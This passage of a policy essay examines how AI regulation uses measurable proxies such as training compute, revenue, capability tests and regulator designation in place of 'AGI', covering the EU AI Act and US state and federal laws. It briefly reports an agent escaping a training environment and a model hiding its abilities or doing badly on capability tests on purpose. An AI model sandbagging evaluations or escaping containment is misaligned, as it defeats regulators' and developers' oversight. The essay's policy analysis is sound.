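OpenAI suggests perplexity as the scale, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next, so a model that gives each of those words a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the idea a week earlier and published scores for the company's models.

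Perplexity can rank models that predict the same text, but OpenAI wants limits relative to people. Someone would have to decide which score corresponds to human intelligence, and predicting the next word is not what people usually mean by intelligence. The provision for growing human abilities could also weaken the limits. If people become more capable mainly by using AI, each new model would raise the human standard and so justify a higher limit for the next one.

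The post does describe one actual restriction. In September, after an agent had escaped from a training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced more definite measures on the day of the post. According to Landymore, Anthropic will delay training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Outsiders could check the waiting period with only two dates, but Anthropic would still decide which models count as "frontier".

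## Measurable substitutes for AGI in regulation and licensing

A company can set its own terms for a voluntary pause, but a law needs a test that companies can't adjust. Several laws and bills get one by leaving out "AGI" and using a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the property legislators care about. The usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication.

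Brockman's announcement of the AGI era in September did not change OpenAI's duties under European law. Those duties depend mainly on how much computation OpenAI used to train Astra, which it can calculate without a theory of intelligence.

### "Significant generality" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and are capable of "competently performing a wide range of ...". A judge applying this definition would face some of the same questions that AGI raises, such as how wide the range must be and when two tasks are distinct. But the bar is far lower, because the definition includes no comparison with people.

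The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission uses this simpler test because it decided that it could not list all the tasks such a model must be able to do.

The threshold is based on the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. Its draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised it because the models below 10^23 in its original sample came from non-commercial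 research groups, and it didn't consider these models typical of those the Act should cover.

The compute threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech passes the test because it generates text, but the Commission would not count it as general-purpose. A model below the threshold can count if it is unusually versatile. When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached the threshold and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

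The guidelines don't bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so companies have good reason to follow them.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Developers of general-purpose models mainly have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models "with systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

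The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 27, has the same threshold.

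A company that wants to rebut the presumption goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure and the method behind it.
2. It can argue in the notification that the model is an exception. The company has to supply the evidence, such as test results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them.
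3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument and gives reasons. The heavier duties apply while the company waits.
4. If the Commission accepts, the duties end. The company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The company can't rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission considers that a model that needs safeguards against a systemic risk still presents that risk. The company can instead try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, but this will be harder to argue if it has told customers otherwise.

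The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It may consider criteria such as the number of users and the model's access to tools. A company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It does not approve models in advance, and The Next Web reports that it can evaluate a model only once the model is on the market.

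### Compute tests in the United States

American legislators have mostly set the training compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. A model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train would be subject to the EU's heavier duties but would not meet any of the tests in this table.

| Law or bill | Models covered | Companies with extra duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Law |
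| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Discussion draft of June 2, 2026 |
| S. 2938 | AI systems above 10^26 operations | No separate class | Bill |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a foundation model is trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to many tasks. California's definition therefore also includes generality, but this is unlikely to cause many disputes, because a company that uses 10^26 operations to train a model nearly always wants it to be general.

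New York's legislators first wrote a more complicated test into the RAISE Act. A model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that aligned the definitions with California's. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

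Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (2026) wrote the federal draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its compute test includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer. The draft exempts any developer whose revenue, with its affiliates, was $50 million or less in the previous year.

The laws and bills also differ in who may change what they cover. California's legislators considered letting the state's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers but removed that provision, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology sends them recommendations every year. It must consider federal and international thresholds, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition by rule,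 subject to Congress's approval, according to Congress Docket.

### Estimating the compute

For the usual kind of language model, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

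Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

A training total of 9 × 10^24 operations is just under the EU's threshold. If the developer doubles the training data, the total becomes 1.8 × 10^25 and the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The model would still need more than five times as much compute to reach the American threshold.

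Regulators can check the figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, take about 26 days to reach 9 × 10^24 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, recommends requiring both estimates. It cites earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two when some of the inputs were guesses. An error of that size is small for most scientific purposes, but it is as large as the difference between the two models above.

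The Commission accepts an estimate if the company believes, as best it can judge, that it is within 30% of the true figure. A company that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 might have used 1.17 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold without knowing it.

The formula also assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of them, and only those count. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, half as much as the smaller model in the example.

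The hardest question is which computation to include. Under the guidelines, a company that uses one model to generate training data for another must count the compute used to generate that data, including any it discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. But if it uses distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger "parent" model, it need not count the compute used to train the parent. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent, distill it, and report only a few times 10^24 FLOP for the version it sells.

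New York's original law applied to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, while California's law doesn't mention distillation, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York seems to have dropped the provision when it adopted California's definition.

### Should the line move up or down?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose training a model with a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the requirement falls threefold every year. After t years it will be 10^26 / 3^t, which reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 when 3^t = 10, or after log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years. A company could then train a model with this ability and stay below the EU's threshold. It could stay below the American threshold of 10^26 almost immediately.

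The threefold rate is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The drop takes 3.3 years at a twofold annual rate and one year at a tenfold rate. Erben and colleagues point out that measuring the rate at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, so regulators can't look it up. They add that efficiency breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so even a good average could be misleading.

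Companies have mostly used these compute savings to train larger models, which weakens the apparent case for lowering the threshold every year. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 18 months, and a threshold that once covered only a handful of leading models soon covers ordinary ones. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, too wide a range to be much help to a regulator deciding how many evaluators to hire.

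Whether the EU should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If the EU wants to watch every model that could, say, help someone make a biological weapon, it should lower the threshold as that ability becomes cheaper. If it wants to study the newest models for signs of what is coming, it should raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues favor the second purpose and recommend 10^26, with reviews twice a year, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would deal with the spread of older abilities mainly by other means.

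The Act's definition supports them, since it refers to the most advanced models rather than a fixed level of danger. But a model that could help with a weapon in 2026 will not become harmless in 2028 just because better models exist. It may become less dangerous if society has built defenses in the meantime, which Erben and colleagues consider another possible reason to raise the threshold.

Governments also have economic motives. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). By April it had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of additional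 models were about to cross it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### Compute against the alternatives

The best argument for regulating AI models by their training compute is that officials can measure it early. A company knows its compute budget before it trains a model, when there is nothing yet to test. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the most suitable way to find the models that deserve closer scrutiny. The AI company Cohere objects in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Both can be right if officials use compute only to choose which models to examine, and use something else to decide what happens to those models.

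| Proxy | What it misses | How companies can game it | Who updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Abilities that come from cheap later training, or from letting a model reason for longer | Distill a larger model, or stop just below the line | The Commission in the EU, mostly legislatures in the US |
| Capability tests | Abilities that nobody thought to test | Make the model do badly on purpose | Whoever writes the tests |
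| Revenue | Dangerous models from new or small companies | Postpone sales | Legislatures |
| Designation by a regulator | Models the regulator knows too little about | Lobby, or withhold information | The regulator, one model at a time |

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring the dangers people fear. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The Next Web reports that Astra reached this level and that OpenAI blocked its most advanced cyber abilities before releasing it. Because the threshold refers to a specific danger, OpenAI could apply it without deciding whether Astra was AGI. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the process and could change both.

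A regulator could use a broader test. One study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining many existing benchmarks into a few underlying measures of capability and using those to identify the most advanced models. The Commission would no longer need compute to identify them, but it would have to choose the benchmarks, and its choice can favor one kind of ability over another. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes adding safety tests to capability tests, but acknowledges that safety tests are still at an early stage.

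A company wants the highest score it can get in a launch announcement, but it will want a low one if a high score brings inspections. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the software around the model, and a company facing regulation would naturally submit the lower result. The model might also hide what it can do, which S. 2938 includes in its definition of "scheming behavior", according to Congress Docket. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asks for capability tests as an "optional alternative" to compute thresholds. If companies could choose between the two, they would presumably choose whichever one left their model unregulated.

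Revenue shows how easily a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a new laboratory raises $2 billion from investors, trains a model with 10^27 operations and hasn't sold anything yet. It would have the lighter duties in California, and it wouldn't count as a frontier developer under the federal draft. The number of users is a better measure for some risks. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* gives the example of bias, which becomes a problem for society when very many people rely on the same model.

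**Designation** can cover a dangerous model that falls outside every formula. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Because the benchmarks are secret, companies can't easily train a model to do well or badly on them, but outsiders also can't check whether they are any good. This lack of outside scrutiny matters less while the program is voluntary, as it is under the order. If designation brought heavy penalties, a company would need a way to challenge it, as it has in the EU.

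### When should officials require a license?

A licensing trigger can fail in two ways, by holding up a harmless system or by letting a dangerous one through. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, C_false the cost of wrongly acting and C_miss the cost of wrongly failing to act. If officials require a license, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C_false. If they don't, it is p × C_miss. They should therefore act when p × C_miss is the larger of the two, which is the same as:

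p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose testers estimate a 5% chance that a new model would help somebody cause a disaster that kills 1,000 people. Licensing would delay the model by three months and prevent the disaster. If the model is harmless, the delay costs its developer and customers $300 million. An official who values each life at $12 million puts the cost of the disaster at $12 billion. The official therefore requires a license if the chance of disaster is above 0.3 / 12.3, or 2.4%, as it is here.

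A colleague might accept all these facts but also count the patients who will wait three months longer for treatments that the model could help discover. If that raises the cost of delay to $3 billion, the threshold becomes 3 / 15, or 20%, and the model should go on sale. Someone who worries that the disaster would harm many later generations might put its cost at $1 trillion, and would require a license even at a probability of 0.03%. These people agree about what the model can do and how likely the disaster is, but they disagree about whose losses count and how much, and the formula can't settle that disagreement.

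The example also assumes that licensing always works. If officials catch only half of the dangerous models, they should halve C_miss in the formula. This raises the first official's threshold to 4.8% and makes the case for a license very weak.

Light duties justify a much lower trigger. If a law required only a report that cost $1 million, and such reports prevented one disaster in a hundred, the first official should demand one at any probability above 0.8%. The EU's arrangement makes sense on this reasoning, since it requires paperwork for most models above 10^23 and serious safety work above 10^25. But nobody knows how the probability of danger rises with compute, so nobody can derive those numbers. Erben and colleagues describe even the link between capabilities and systemic risk as poorly understood.

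Obernolte and Trahan's draft would write a similar trade-off into law. Licensed private auditors would assess whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack by the model. The auditor would start with a simple count of operations but might then have to decide how large a speedup in medical research would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of 50 deaths.

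### Do proxies remove the contested concept or hide it?

Proxies remove some disputes. Chollet and an economist who defines AGI by paid work could agree on whether a training run used 10^25 FLOP, and a company can calculate this before the run starts. Legislators have also stipulated the category "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Hardly anyone will compete for that label, because it brings duties and no prestige, so it doesn't express approval, as Gallie thought a contested concept must.

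Critics can answer that the law still relies on contested terms. In the EU, training a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that it is among the most advanced. If a company rebuts that presumption, officials have to rank the models, which is hard when two of them each lead on a different test, as Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did. Choosing the threshold also involves values, since people who fear a catastrophe and people who fear that Europe will fall behind can accept the same forecasts and still want different thresholds.

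I think the critics are right that a dispute remains, but it is now mostly about how much risk is acceptable and who should pay to reduce it, rather than what general intelligence is. Democracies argue about these questions all the time for medicines, cars and power stations. A numerical threshold also applies to every company until the next review, so a judge doesn't have to reopen the question in each case.

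With a numerical threshold, a dispute over values can pass for a technical adjustment. Raising a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would free many models from safety duties, yet it looks like a matter for engineers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made the same complaint about definitions of AGI. Legislators could reduce the problem by stating whether the threshold is meant to follow the newest models or to catch a particular danger. People could then at least tell whether a later change served that purpose.

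Proxies are a poorer choice for a license between two companies than for regulation. A developer usually wants to stay below a regulator's threshold, and has to settle for a smaller model to do so. If the 2019 agreement had ended Microsoft's rights to any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, the clause would have been clear, but OpenAI could have triggered it whenever it liked by training a model for a few more weeks.
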